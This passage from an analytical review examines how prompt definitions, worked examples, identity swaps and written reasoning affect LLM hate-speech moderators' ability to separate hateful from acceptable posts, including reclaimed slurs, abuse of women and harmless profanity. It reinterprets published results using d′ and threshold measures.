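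A second task gives better evidence that definitions can help. The models had to classify how each post used the slur, choosing from eight categories such as quotation, sarcasm, recollection and discussion of the slur itself. The plain prompt only named the categories, while the steered prompt explained them. Accuracy rose from 25% to 41% for Gemma 2, from 23% to 30% for Llama 3 and from 35% to 40% for GPT-4o. Flagging less often can't produce these gains, because the task has no single threshold to move. But Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 41% to 23% on the b-word, and WildChat's fell from 28% to 5% overall because it started using only three of the categories, whatever the post said.

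### Definitions repeated in the explanations

Most of the prompted models also explained their labels, and steering changed the vocabulary of these explanations. The steered prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion of someone. Chance and Chang looked for the words most characteristic of the explanations given under each prompt. Words from the definitions ranked near the top with the steered prompt, but none did with the plain prompt.

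The words copied from the prompt appeared in explanations for both verdicts. "Reclamatory", which occurs only in the steered prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory, and ranked second for the other two slurs. The models had described some uses of the b-word as affectionate or playful, but these more specific descriptions disappeared once definitions were added, and the explanations for all three slurs used the same few terms, such as "identity" and "pride".

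Chance and Chang conclude that the models used the definitions to explain any decision rather than to make one. The word counts are weak evidence for this. A model that applied the definition properly would also write "reclamatory" when it rejected a post, as in "this use is not reclamatory because it expresses no pride". The counts ignore negation. Chance and Chang point this out for the word "positive", which ranked high in explanations of derogatory verdicts because the models mentioned its absence. The loss of detail is a more serious problem, because a moderator reviewing an appeal learns more from "the friend replied with laughing emojis" than from a restatement of the policy.

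### What happened to ShieldGemma's scores

ShieldGemma takes a written policy and a post, and returns the probability that the post breaks the policy. Chance and Chang counted a post as "derogatory" if that probability was above 0.5. In the plain condition they used the system's documented policy on hate speech, which prohibits racial slurs, among other things. In the steered condition they added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy.

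The statement lowered the probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the rise to a uniform drop in the scores rather than to any improvement in telling the two kinds of post apart.

ShieldGemma's average score dropped about twice as much for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, which moved the two averages 0.07 further apart. This could mean that its judgement improved. But it could also happen if the statement lowered the log odds of a violation by the same amount for every post, because probabilities have less room to move near 0 and 1. If the log odds fell by 1, for example, a post at 0.98 would drop only to 0.95, while one at 0.60 would drop to 0.36. A uniform change in log odds would therefore produce a larger average drop for reclaimed posts if derogatory posts tended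 to start closer to 1.

The effect also differed between slurs:

| Slur | Average change, reclaimed posts | Average change, derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For the n-word, scores for reclaimed and derogatory posts fell by similar amounts. For the b-word, scores fell slightly more for derogatory posts, the opposite of the intended effect. Most of the overall difference therefore probably came from the f-word. If the three slurs contributed equal numbers of each kind of post, the average change for the f-word would be about −0.22 for reclaimed posts and 0 for derogatory ones. That would be the selective effect supporters of policy text hope for, but only for one slur.

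The rise in F1 also doesn't show whether the added statement improved ShieldGemma's judgement, because flagging less can by itself raise the score considerably. A system that never flagged anything would have an F1 of 0.74 on these posts, higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64. With the statement added, ShieldGemma's accuracy was no higher than 0.59, which together with its F1 implies that it let through at least 45% of the derogatory posts and that its d′ was at most about 0.4. It was therefore still poor at this task, even if the statement improved its judgement.

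Researchers could test whether the statement does more than a change in threshold would. They could take ShieldGemma's scores from the plain condition and raise the threshold above 0.5 until it passed as many reclaimed posts as it did with the statement, then compare how many derogatory posts got through each way. If the numbers were similar, the platform could adjust the threshold and leave the policy unchanged. If fewer got through with the statement, the wording would have improved ShieldGemma's judgement.

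### A prompt that changed several things at once

The models that received the full steered prompt present a further difficulty. The plain prompt described the model as a content moderation assistant. The steered prompt described it as an expert in sociolinguistics and online communities, and instructed it to consider the social and cultural context and to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur.

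The assumption about the author is the most important of these changes, because the annotators had received the same one. Chance and colleagues report that the correct answers came from a question in the IYKYK study that began "Suppose the author is in-group". With the plain prompt, the models had to guess who the author was. A model that imagined a white author of a post containing the n-word could reasonably answer "derogatory", and would then be marked wrong because the annotators had answered a different question. Some of the improvement after steering may therefore come from telling the models who was speaking, as the second group of critics recommends.

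Four versions of the prompt would separate the effects: one with neither addition, one with only the definitions, one with only the statement about the author, and one with both. The role would have to be the same in all four. ShieldGemma's test avoids most of this confusion because only the policy changed, but the change added an exemption rather than a definition.

Chance and Chang argue that definitions in a prompt cannot provide the contextual judgement this task needs. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that one prompt helped some models from 2024 or earlier and made others worse. They acknowledge that they did not test examples from the communities or prompts with retrieved material.

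A definition can improve separation when it gives the model information it lacked. If a forum bans film spoilers and the prompt doesn't mention the rule, the model can distinguish forbidden posts from permitted ones only by luck. An exception for reclaimed slurs may help in the same way if the model would otherwise treat every slur as a violation, though the model still has to recognise which posts the exception covers.

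### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence is about chatbots refusing dangerous requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, then calculated d′ and c.

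They wrote eight kinds of system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity. The vague version only named the priority, the explicit version gave the conditions under which the priority applied, and the third also included an instruction for doubtful cases, such as to refuse.

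Clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse. Their average refusal threshold, c, fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with the fullest ones. Their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones barely changed, with average d′ values of 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A model with these average values would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones with the vague prompt, and 80% and 6% with the fullest.

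The second drop is unsurprising, because an instruction to refuse in doubtful cases is a direct request for a lower threshold. The first drop is more relevant to moderation, because policy texts also state the conditions under which a rule applies. Stating those conditions here made 12 of the 13 models more likely to refuse, without making them better on average at choosing what to refuse.

The kind of prompt had some effect on separation, with an average d′ of 2.46 for prompts to answer directly and 2.25 for prompts to rely on evidence. But the choice of model had a far larger effect, so a platform with poor separation may gain more from changing its model than from rewriting its policy.

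Gupta and Tanwisuth studied how models refuse requests, which is a different task from judging posts. They gave the three commercial models only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results for each of those models are rough. The models were also already good at recognising unsafe requests, so clearer instructions had less room to improve them. Spelling out a policy might help more when it contains an unusual exception.

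*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a prompt states how common an answer is. In the 14 comparisons where the threshold had room to move, it moved reliably every time, while d′ changed reliably in only three. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge should raise the log odds of that answer by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Models trained only to predict text raised them by 6% to 51% of that amount, and the shift was nearly the same from text to text.

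A moderation prompt can have this effect by accident. Telling a model that most posts containing a certain slur are friendly gives it a base rate, which may be accurate and useful but doesn't indicate which posts are friendly. If the model reacts like those in the experiment, it will become more lenient towards hostile posts too.

### Worked examples

Sample posts in a prompt can show distinctions that are hard to define, such as how affectionate teasing differs from an insult. They can also move the threshold, so they need the same test as definitions.

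In *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on tweets in which any hatred was indirect. They compared several ways of choosing examples for the prompt from a collection of labelled tweets, including at random, by similar wording, and by favouring tweets about the same group or a similar one. Their own method started with the examples about similar groups. It switched to similarly worded examples if the first ones were too unlike the new tweet and the model had based its verdict on a phrase of one to three words.

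Their published error rates allow a calculation of d′ and c for each method:

| Examples in the prompt | Hateful tweets flagged | Acceptable tweets flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 34.0% | 1.12 | −0.1 |
| Eight, at random | 75.7% | 32.1% | 1.16 | −0.1 |
| Eight, similar wording | 74.7% | 25.6% | 1.32 | 0.0 |
| Eight, same or similar group | 73.4% | 25.3% | 1.29 | 0.0 |
| Eight, combined method | 77.7% | 22.6% | 1.51 | 0.0 |

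Random examples made almost no difference. Well-chosen ones helped the model separate hateful tweets from acceptable ones. With the combined method, it flagged a third fewer acceptable tweets and caught slightly more hateful ones. Changing the threshold alone couldn't do both. The model still made mistakes that depend on tone, such as passing "I have even less sympathy for refugees now" as a personal opinion when the annotators had marked it as hateful.

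The experiment by Dorn and colleagues gives similar evidence for reclaimed slurs. Telling LLaMA 2 the author's identity hardly helped by itself, but adding solved examples to that prompt raised the model's d′ on in-group posts to about 1.6, from about 0.7 with the plain prompt. Mistral did not benefit from the combined prompt.

The Avahi team entered a more elaborate system in the MultiPRIDE competition. *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt containing definitions, information about known reclaimed terms, and labelled posts that a search program had selected for their similarity in meaning to the new post. The paper calls the model Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the identifier it gives belongs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024. The team's win in English may therefore be weaker evidence about recent models than the name suggests.

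Avahi also won by only about 0.01. In Italian, without biographies, it scored 0.79, well below the 0.87 that Ferrando and colleagues report for the small trained model they supplied as a baseline. Since the prompt combined several kinds of help, we can't tell from these scores how much the examples contributed.

Avahi's threshold for calling a post reclaimed seems to have varied by language. It called 10% of posts reclaimed in English and 21% in Italian, close to the annotators' 9% and 19% for the whole dataset. In Spanish, it called 34% of posts reclaimed, while the annotators had marked only 15%. Its average stated confidence was similar in every language, between 0.86 and 0.89. A platform that checked such a system only in English would miss the excess in Spanish.

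The English runner-up used written rules without examples. Visconti and Manzi (2026), in *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE*, first ran a small trained classifier, then had Llama 4 Scout, a larger open model, check its low-confidence answers. One rule was to treat a slur combined with "we" or "I" as a sign that the author belonged to the group. Llama did worse when it judged all the posts by itself, and when it judged the low-confidence posts without being asked to check the classifier's answer.

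Visconti and Manzi think rules help only if they match how the annotators understood the task, and they found cases where no rule could help. In two English tweets, users reported that somebody else had used the f-slur as an insult. Most annotators labelled the slur as reclaimed in one tweet but not in the other. Retrieved examples wouldn't solve this, because the model could receive either tweet, with its opposite label, as a guide to judging the other.

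Small models can also call too many posts reclaimed, the opposite of the over-flagging in earlier experiments. In *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) prompted two Qwen models without examples on 218 Italian posts, 42 of which were reclaimed. The smaller model called 216 of the posts reclaimed. The larger one, which also saw each poster's biography, recognised 29 of the 42 but wrongly called 107 of the other 176 reclaimed. Its d′ for detecting reclaimed use was about 0.2, so low that any threshold would produce many mistakes.

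Crescenzi and colleagues also found that the source of the examples matters. They retrieved posts from an Italian collection that other researchers had labelled for hatred of LGBTQ+ people, not for reclaimed use, and gave them to a trained classifier instead of putting them in a prompt. The share of reclaimed posts that the classifier recognised fell from 81% to 70%. The team attributes the drop to the many hostile uses of slurs in the collection, which made the classifier less likely to label a slur as reclaimed.

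Kim and Lee avoided this problem by taking their examples from the same dataset as the test posts, where the labels followed the same standard. A platform would need examples that people had labelled under its own policy, including friendly and hostile uses of each slur. It would have to relabel them whenever the exception changed, which would remove part of the convenience that made prompts attractive.

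## Whether one definition is applied equally to every target group

Researchers usually calculate d′ and c over all the posts in a test, whichever group the posts are about. Both measures could improve while a model still caught insults against Muslims more reliably than the same insults against women. Checking for this requires sentences that are identical except for the group they name.

### One sentence, seven groups

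HateCheck, the test suite that Dragomir and Melis and colleagues used to compare definitions, contains many such sentences. Its creators wrote templates with a blank for the target group, such as "I have so much disdain for these ___." They filled the blanks with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. An identity swap replaces one group with another and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

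Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use the swap to calculate what they call excess error. For each template, they take the model's error on one group and subtract its average error on the other six, then average the result over all templates:

Δ(g) = (1 ÷ number of templates) × Σ over templates t of [ e(t, g) − ⅙ × Σ over the other groups h of e(t, h) ]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model is wrong about template t when the template names group g, and 0 if it is right. Suppose a model flags "___ are just so sickening" for every group except women. For this template, women score 1 − 0 = 1. Muslims score 0 − ⅙ = −⅙, because the model was right about them and wrong about one of the other six groups. The remaining five groups also score −⅙. If the model missed all seven versions, every group would score 0, so the measure does not detect mistakes that affect all groups equally.

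Wang and Song calculate excess error separately for hateful templates, where an error is missed hate, and for acceptable ones, where it is over-flagging.

### Missed hate about women

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven target groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 acceptable. The prompt named hate speech as the subject but didn't define it, and asked for a verdict, a confidence score and a brief reason.

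All four models did very well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, scoring between 0.953 and 0.966 on the whole suite. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of acceptable sentences that a model judged correctly. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four, but its gap was 0.6 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

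Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 of the 325 hateful templates. Its scores imply about 18 misses for the other six groups combined, 15 of them about immigrants. Earlier classifiers had the same weakness. Wang and Song note that those tested on HateCheck in 2021 made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

The models' reasons suggest how they went wrong. DeepSeek did not flag "I have so much disdain for these women", on the grounds that it expressed "personal disdain" and lacked a protected target. When the same sentence was about trans people, DeepSeek flagged it as "strong disdain toward transgender people as a group".

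To see how common this was, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for phrases that denied an attack on a group or presented it as personal. They found such phrases in the reasons for 22 of Hy4's 30 misses about women, but in only 4% of its reasons for flagging the same templates about other groups. The search may exaggerate the contrast, because one pattern counts hostility "toward a woman" as personal and has no equivalent for, say, a Muslim. The models may also have produced their reasons to justify a verdict they had already reached, since the prompt listed the verdict first.

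One objection is that swapping the group's name can change more than the group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, point out that such tests assume no special interaction between the group's name and the rest of the sentence. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that Muslim" draws attention to her religion. A reader could therefore reasonably see a threat against "that woman" as personal and the same threat against "that Muslim" as an attack on a group.

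This might excuse some of the misses, but not "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also passed. The models didn't consistently treat personal abuse as outside the definition either. GLM passed "I really am just going to murder that woman" as an exaggerated outburst at an individual, yet all four models flagged "She should be killed", which HateCheck counts as not hateful because it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. A model that treats ordinary personal abuse as hate speech can't consistently excuse abuse of women as personal. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of targets the definition doesn't protect.

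### Adding a definition that protects women

A definition should help if the models missed these sentences because the prompt didn't say whom to protect. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt and repeated the test on all 2,947 sentences from the shared templates. Under this definition, abuse counts as hate speech only if it attacks a protected group as a whole or somebody "for being a part of that group". The definition lists ten protected characteristics, including sex and gender identity.

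| Model and target group | Excess missed hate, no definition | Excess missed hate, with definition | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 points | 6.7 points | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 points | 2.6 points | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 points | 6.7 points | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

GLM's gap for women fell only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.5 points. The intervals show how much the results vary when Wang and Song redraw the templates at random. Both intervals for women include zero, so neither change is statistically significant.

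Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap for women unchanged, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. DeepSeek's interval includes both a slight rise and a fall of 4.1 points, which would almost close its gap. DeepSeek's count of missed hateful sentences about women fell from 16 to 9. That would be a large improvement if it were real, but with so few errors, the test can't distinguish it from chance.

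The test shows that the definition didn't remove the bias. With the definition in the prompt, the 95% interval for the remaining gap was 4.1 to 9.6 points for Hy4 and 1.0 to 4.5 points for DeepSeek. The policy protects women and the other groups equally, so these gaps are residual bias.

Some of Hy4's apparent improvement also came from doing worse on another group. Its misses about women fell from 30 to 27, which accounts for about 0.9 points. The other 0.6 points, approximately, came from additional misses about immigrants, which raised the average that the formula compares women against. A platform that tracked only the gap could mistake that second part for better protection of women.

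Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about immigrants because HateCheck treats immigrants as a protected group, while the definition mentions "national or ethnic origin" but not immigration status. Hy4 passed 13 sentences it had previously flagged, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. This is a defensible reading of the text, so the increase in misses reflects a fault in the definition rather than residual bias. It also shows that Hy4 didn't simply ignore the definition.

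Wang and Song infer that models follow a definition more readily when it omits a group than when it includes one. This is still a guess, because the definition omitted only one group and the effect was clear in only one model. Another possibility is that listing sex as a protected characteristic didn't address the models' most common reason for passing a sentence, which was that it attacked an individual. The phrase "for being a part of that group" may even have encouraged this reasoning. With the definition in the prompt, DeepSeek still passed the threat to murder "that woman" on the grounds that it didn't target her for belonging to a protected group. A policy could instead state that hostility towards "women like you" counts as an attack on women, but Wang and Song tested only one definition, so whether this would work better is unknown.

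### Why most gaps in over-flagging shrank

Over-flagging rates for different groups come from different sets of sentences, because HateCheck contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group, which at first made over-flagging seem as uneven as missed hate. But 8 of its 13 errors on acceptable sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs.

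On the shared templates, which contain no reclaimed slurs, GLM's excess over-flagging for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Reclaimed slurs can't explain this remaining gap, although Wang and Song attribute it to them too. They explain the part of the gap that disappeared when the comparison was limited to shared templates. The remaining gap amounts to three or four templates out of 96, too few to say much about its cause.

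Most of the other gaps in over-flagging also shrank under the identity swap, but the gaps in missed hate about women persisted. Over-flagging still harms in-group authors who use reclaimed slurs and lose their posts for it. A platform that ran only identity swaps would miss this harm, because sentences with reclaimed slurs have no exact equivalent for every group.

The two kinds of gap also need different remedies. An exception for reclaimed use might reduce the over-flagging, but it would not help with the hateful sentences about women, which the models failed to flag even though the definition covers them.

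### Quotations that oppose hate

Counter-speech often has to quote the hate speech it challenges. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of HateCheck's 173 examples of such quotations, or 16%. Its stated reasons described the hateful words as a quotation but cited their repetition as the problem. The errors were spread evenly across the target groups, so MiniMax misapplied the rule equally to all of them.

This is much better than the small Llama model in Dragomir's experiment, which got at most 34% of such quotations right under any definition. But a 16% error rate would still be a problem for people who spend their time answering abuse.

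When Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on counter-speech in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, its error rate varied by target group. It wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jewish people, 9% for people of colour and about 1% for women. The replies differed between groups, so their wording could explain some of the variation. The error rate was also higher for replies containing quotation marks (29%) than for those without (7%), but judging from the percentages, there were probably only seven replies with quotation marks.

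Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them, included solved examples, and told it to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. This raises d′ from about 2.2 to 2.9, so the prompt made GPT-4 better at telling counter-speech from hateful statements, as well as raising its threshold for flagging. The explanation alone cut wrongful flags to 5.4%, and the examples alone cut them to 5.0%.

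These results give some reason for optimism about policy text. A sentence explaining that quoting hate speech is not the same as endorsing it gives the model guidance on a specific difficulty. HateCheck's definition contained no comparable guidance on sentences that attack women in personal terms. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and its success with quotations doesn't show that similar guidance would remove the gap for women in newer models.

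### The same sentences in seven systems

The size of an identity gap depends heavily on the model, as the difference between Hy4 and MiniMax shows. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

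Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group, a description and sometimes a call for action, so each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hateful sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 in Perspective to 0.97 in Mistral's moderation service. Scores from different systems don't necessarily mean the same thing, so this range doesn't show how many posts each system would remove.

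The general language models' decisions allow a more direct comparison. Fasching and Lelkes asked each of the four models to score a sentence from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag it. For each group, they then estimated the score at which the model became more likely than not to flag a sentence, and converted it to the same 0-to-1 scale. For Mistral Large, this threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and around 0.5 for Asian people, so the model would tend to flag a sentence about Christians with a score of 0.45 but pass a sentence about Asian people with the same score.

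A higher threshold for one group doesn't by itself mean weaker protection, because the model may also give higher scores to sentences about that group. Mistral Large, for example, had a threshold above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs, but it often refused to score sentences containing slurs, which makes its results for them less reliable. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services each seemed to use one fixed threshold for every group, about 0.40 and 0.63 respectively, but they could still treat groups unequally by scoring the same sentence differently depending on which group it mentions.

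Some unequal treatment is also justified, because the 125 groups include Nazis, one-percenters and anti-vaxxers as well as Muslims and disabled people, and many policies protect only some of them. Fasching and Lelkes left a definition out of the main prompt to see what each model classified as hate speech by default. Their results therefore show that the systems' classifications differ, but determining which differences between groups are bias would require a particular policy.

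Another test used sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" to see whether a friendly description could outweigh a slur. Sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur had an average score of 0.62 across the systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave sentences with anti-Black slurs scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude's scores seemed to reflect the slur, while those from OpenAI's service seemed to reflect the friendly description.

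Neither reaction is a judgment of context, because these sentences gave no information about the speaker or the conversation. A compliment containing a slur may be reclaimed use, clumsy affection or mockery. A system that scored all such compliments low would avoid flagging in-group authors, but it could also let through abuse disguised as praise.

In a smaller test, Fasching and Lelkes gave the four language models 1,000 sentences under ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech. Each model's verdicts hardly changed between prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, while different models disagreed substantially. This suggests the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. But overall agreement can stay high even when the results for one group change. The 13 additional sentences about immigrants that Hy4 missed would barely lower a measure of agreement, because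 they were less than half a percent of its test, but they more than doubled its gap for immigrants.

All seven systems are now old, and platforms rarely disclose which systems they use. In the Annenberg School for Communication's article *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching said large platforms were "highly likely" to be using or considering such systems.

### From templates to real posts

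Template sentences make it possible to change only the group, but they are much simpler than what people post. To make such tests more realistic, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new sentences for the same groups, in varied styles and lengths. Sentences written by a language model may still lack the replies, private jokes and shared history that give real posts their meaning.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, show that models can score much higher on HateCheck than on real tweets. They took random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, and had three people label each one. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above acceptable ones with few mistakes. The mean across the models they tested was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the real tweets.

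Most of that drop comes from how rare hateful tweets are, rather than from the models judging individual posts far worse. Only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful on average, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.7%. Most HateCheck sentences are hateful, so even a random ranking would score highly there. When hate is this rare, even a small rate of over-flagging can produce more wrongful flags than correct ones. If a model flags 90% of hateful posts and 5% of acceptable ones, and 0.7% of posts are hateful, only about 11% of its flags will be correct.

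Many of the acceptable tweets with the highest hate scores mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. One was a question about who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Counter-speech and news reports are therefore a problem in real tweets as well as in HateCheck's templates.

The evidence on women is less clear. Gender-based hate made up a larger share of the missed hate than of all hate in only 7 of Tonneau and colleagues' 12 samples. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues found that five commercial services generally judged content about women more accurately than content about other groups. Neither result contradicts Wang and Song, who studied different models and held the sentence constant. The abuse of women in the commercial test may have been more explicit than the abuse of other groups, and therefore easier to recognise.

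Researchers can also swap identities in real posts. Hartmann and colleagues compared the scores for 9,190 pairs of sentences from social media posts and 25,738 pairs made from Dixon and colleagues' templates. In each pair, they replaced a minority group with a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight". Both tests showed a bias against LGBTQ+ terms in every service. The differences varied more in the real posts, because the rest of the text affected how much the group's name changed the score.

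That variation is a reason to use real posts, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Replacing "women" with "men" in a complaint about sexual harassment may change what the complaint means, so a different score might be correct.

Another method is to change the text around a post but not the post itself. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put a short introduction before 5,000 harmless news comments, stating what the discussion was about or who was speaking. Attributing the comments to a Republican raised the share that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged by 1.2 percentage points compared with a neutral introduction, while attributing them to a Democrat raised it by 0.4 points. The effects were smaller in GPT-4 Turbo.

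The same study found that about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive terms. The model was more likely to flag comments with such terms, but comments without them were much more common. Tests built around slurs and insults would therefore miss many harmless posts that a platform removes by mistake.

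## Whether written reasoning reduces reliance on slurs and swear words

Chain-of-thought prompting might help with posts that look hateful only because of a single word. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of how platforms use these models against abuse, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe written reasoning as a buffer against "surface-level keyword matching". They say it allows a model to tell hateful uses of a slur from reclaimed or educational ones.

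Writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict may make a model rely less on slurs, because the verdict then depends partly on that reasoning. A model that answers immediately has only the prompt and the post to go on, and a slur in the post may weigh heavily. If it first writes that the author is joking about herself, it can use that sentence in reaching its verdict. But written reasoning can also do harm by giving the slur extra weight, for example if it begins with "this post contains an offensive word".

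Reasoning can't help in this way if the model writes it after the label. Chance and Chang's plain prompt for reclaimed slurs asked for the label first and the reasoning last, so its poor results aren't evidence against the survey's claim.

However, the survey offers little evidence for the claim. For the statement about slurs, it cites only *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, in which Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) compared prompts in several languages. They report that each language often needs its own prompting technique, which gives reason to doubt that any one way of eliciting reasoning helps in every language.

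### Swearing without hatred

Swear words make a good test of keyword matching because they are neither necessary nor sufficient for hate speech. At the March 2026 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, reported experiments on hateful and harmless text, each with and without profanity. A model that relies on swear words will tend to miss hateful sentences that lack them, such as "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia", and flag harmless ones that contain them, such as "The fucking train is late again".

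On real platforms, detection models often mistake harmless swearing for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that detection models scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group.

Ye and colleagues tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B). They ran the open models with and without written reasoning. In the first experiment, they took profane sentences from HateCheck and replaced one profane word in each with a neutral marker. Accuracy on the harmless sentences rose sharply, often to nearly 100%, so the swear word had caused most of the wrongful flags.

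Accuracy on the hateful sentences fell in every model, most in Perspective. This is weaker evidence of reliance on keywords, because the hateful class seems to include slurs as well as ordinary swear words, and hiding a slur can also hide which group the sentence attacks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some hateful sentences may become harmless without the word. When they used a marker that indicated profanity without giving the word, accuracy on the hateful sentences fell much less.

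They also did the reverse, adding a general swear word to the end of sentences that had none. This hardly changed the models' verdicts on hateful sentences, but it made them flag many more harmless ones. For example, a model might pass "The bus was late again" but flag "The bus was late again. Fuck." Some of the changed verdicts may be defensible, because many of HateCheck's harmless sentences name a group, and a swear word right after the name can sound hostile. Accuracy on harmless sentences fell more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Written reasoning reduced this drop in the larger models but often increased it in the smaller ones.

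### What reasoning changed

Ye and colleagues give exact figures for a second dataset, REACT, which contains texts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans. The table shows the share of texts each model flagged when the prompt contained no solved examples. The d′ values, calculated from these shares, measure how well each model separated hateful from harmless texts when both contained profanity.

| Model | Written reasoning | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, with profanity | d′ on profane texts |
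|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 57% | 81% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69% | 89% | 17% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | 64% | 80% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Yes | 65% | 85% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | No | 74% | 90% | 23% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Yes | 68% | 87% | 21% | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 77% | 96% | 17% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 53% | 73% | 11% | 1.8 |

Written reasoning made the two smallest models flag about twice as much harmless swearing. They flagged only 3% to 4% of harmless texts without profanity, so the increase was mostly a reaction to the swear words. Without reasoning, the two larger models were more sensitive to profanity than the smallest two, and reasoning slightly reduced that sensitivity.

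With written reasoning, Gemma wrongly flagged 11% of texts with harmless swearing instead of 17%, but the share of hateful texts without profanity that it missed rose from 23% to 47%. Its threshold for flagging texts had risen, and it had also become worse at separating hateful texts from harmless ones. On profane texts, d′, which measures this separation, fell in all four models, but only Gemma's fall was large.

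These averages are rough because they give equal weight to five sets of texts, one of which appears, from its scores, to have contained only 14 harmless texts with profanity. People also find such texts harder to classify than the others. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of them, compared with at least 92% in the other classes, so a model could hardly score much above 90%.

Reasoning also reduced detection of hate more for some target groups than others. With reasoning, the share of profane hate that Gemma caught fell from 90% to 41% for Ukrainian texts about Russian speakers, but only from 98% to 86% for Russian texts about LGBTQ+ people. The two sets contain different texts, so this isn't as clean a test of bias as swapping the identity within the same text. Still, a platform that turned on reasoning to avoid flagging harmless swearing could protect one group much less than another.

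Solved examples helped more than reasoning did. Without reasoning, adding examples raised d′ on profane texts by 0.2 to 0.8 in all four models. Prompting for reasoning as well removed part of that gain in every model, and the share of hateful texts without profanity that each model detected fell by 8 to 16 percentage points.

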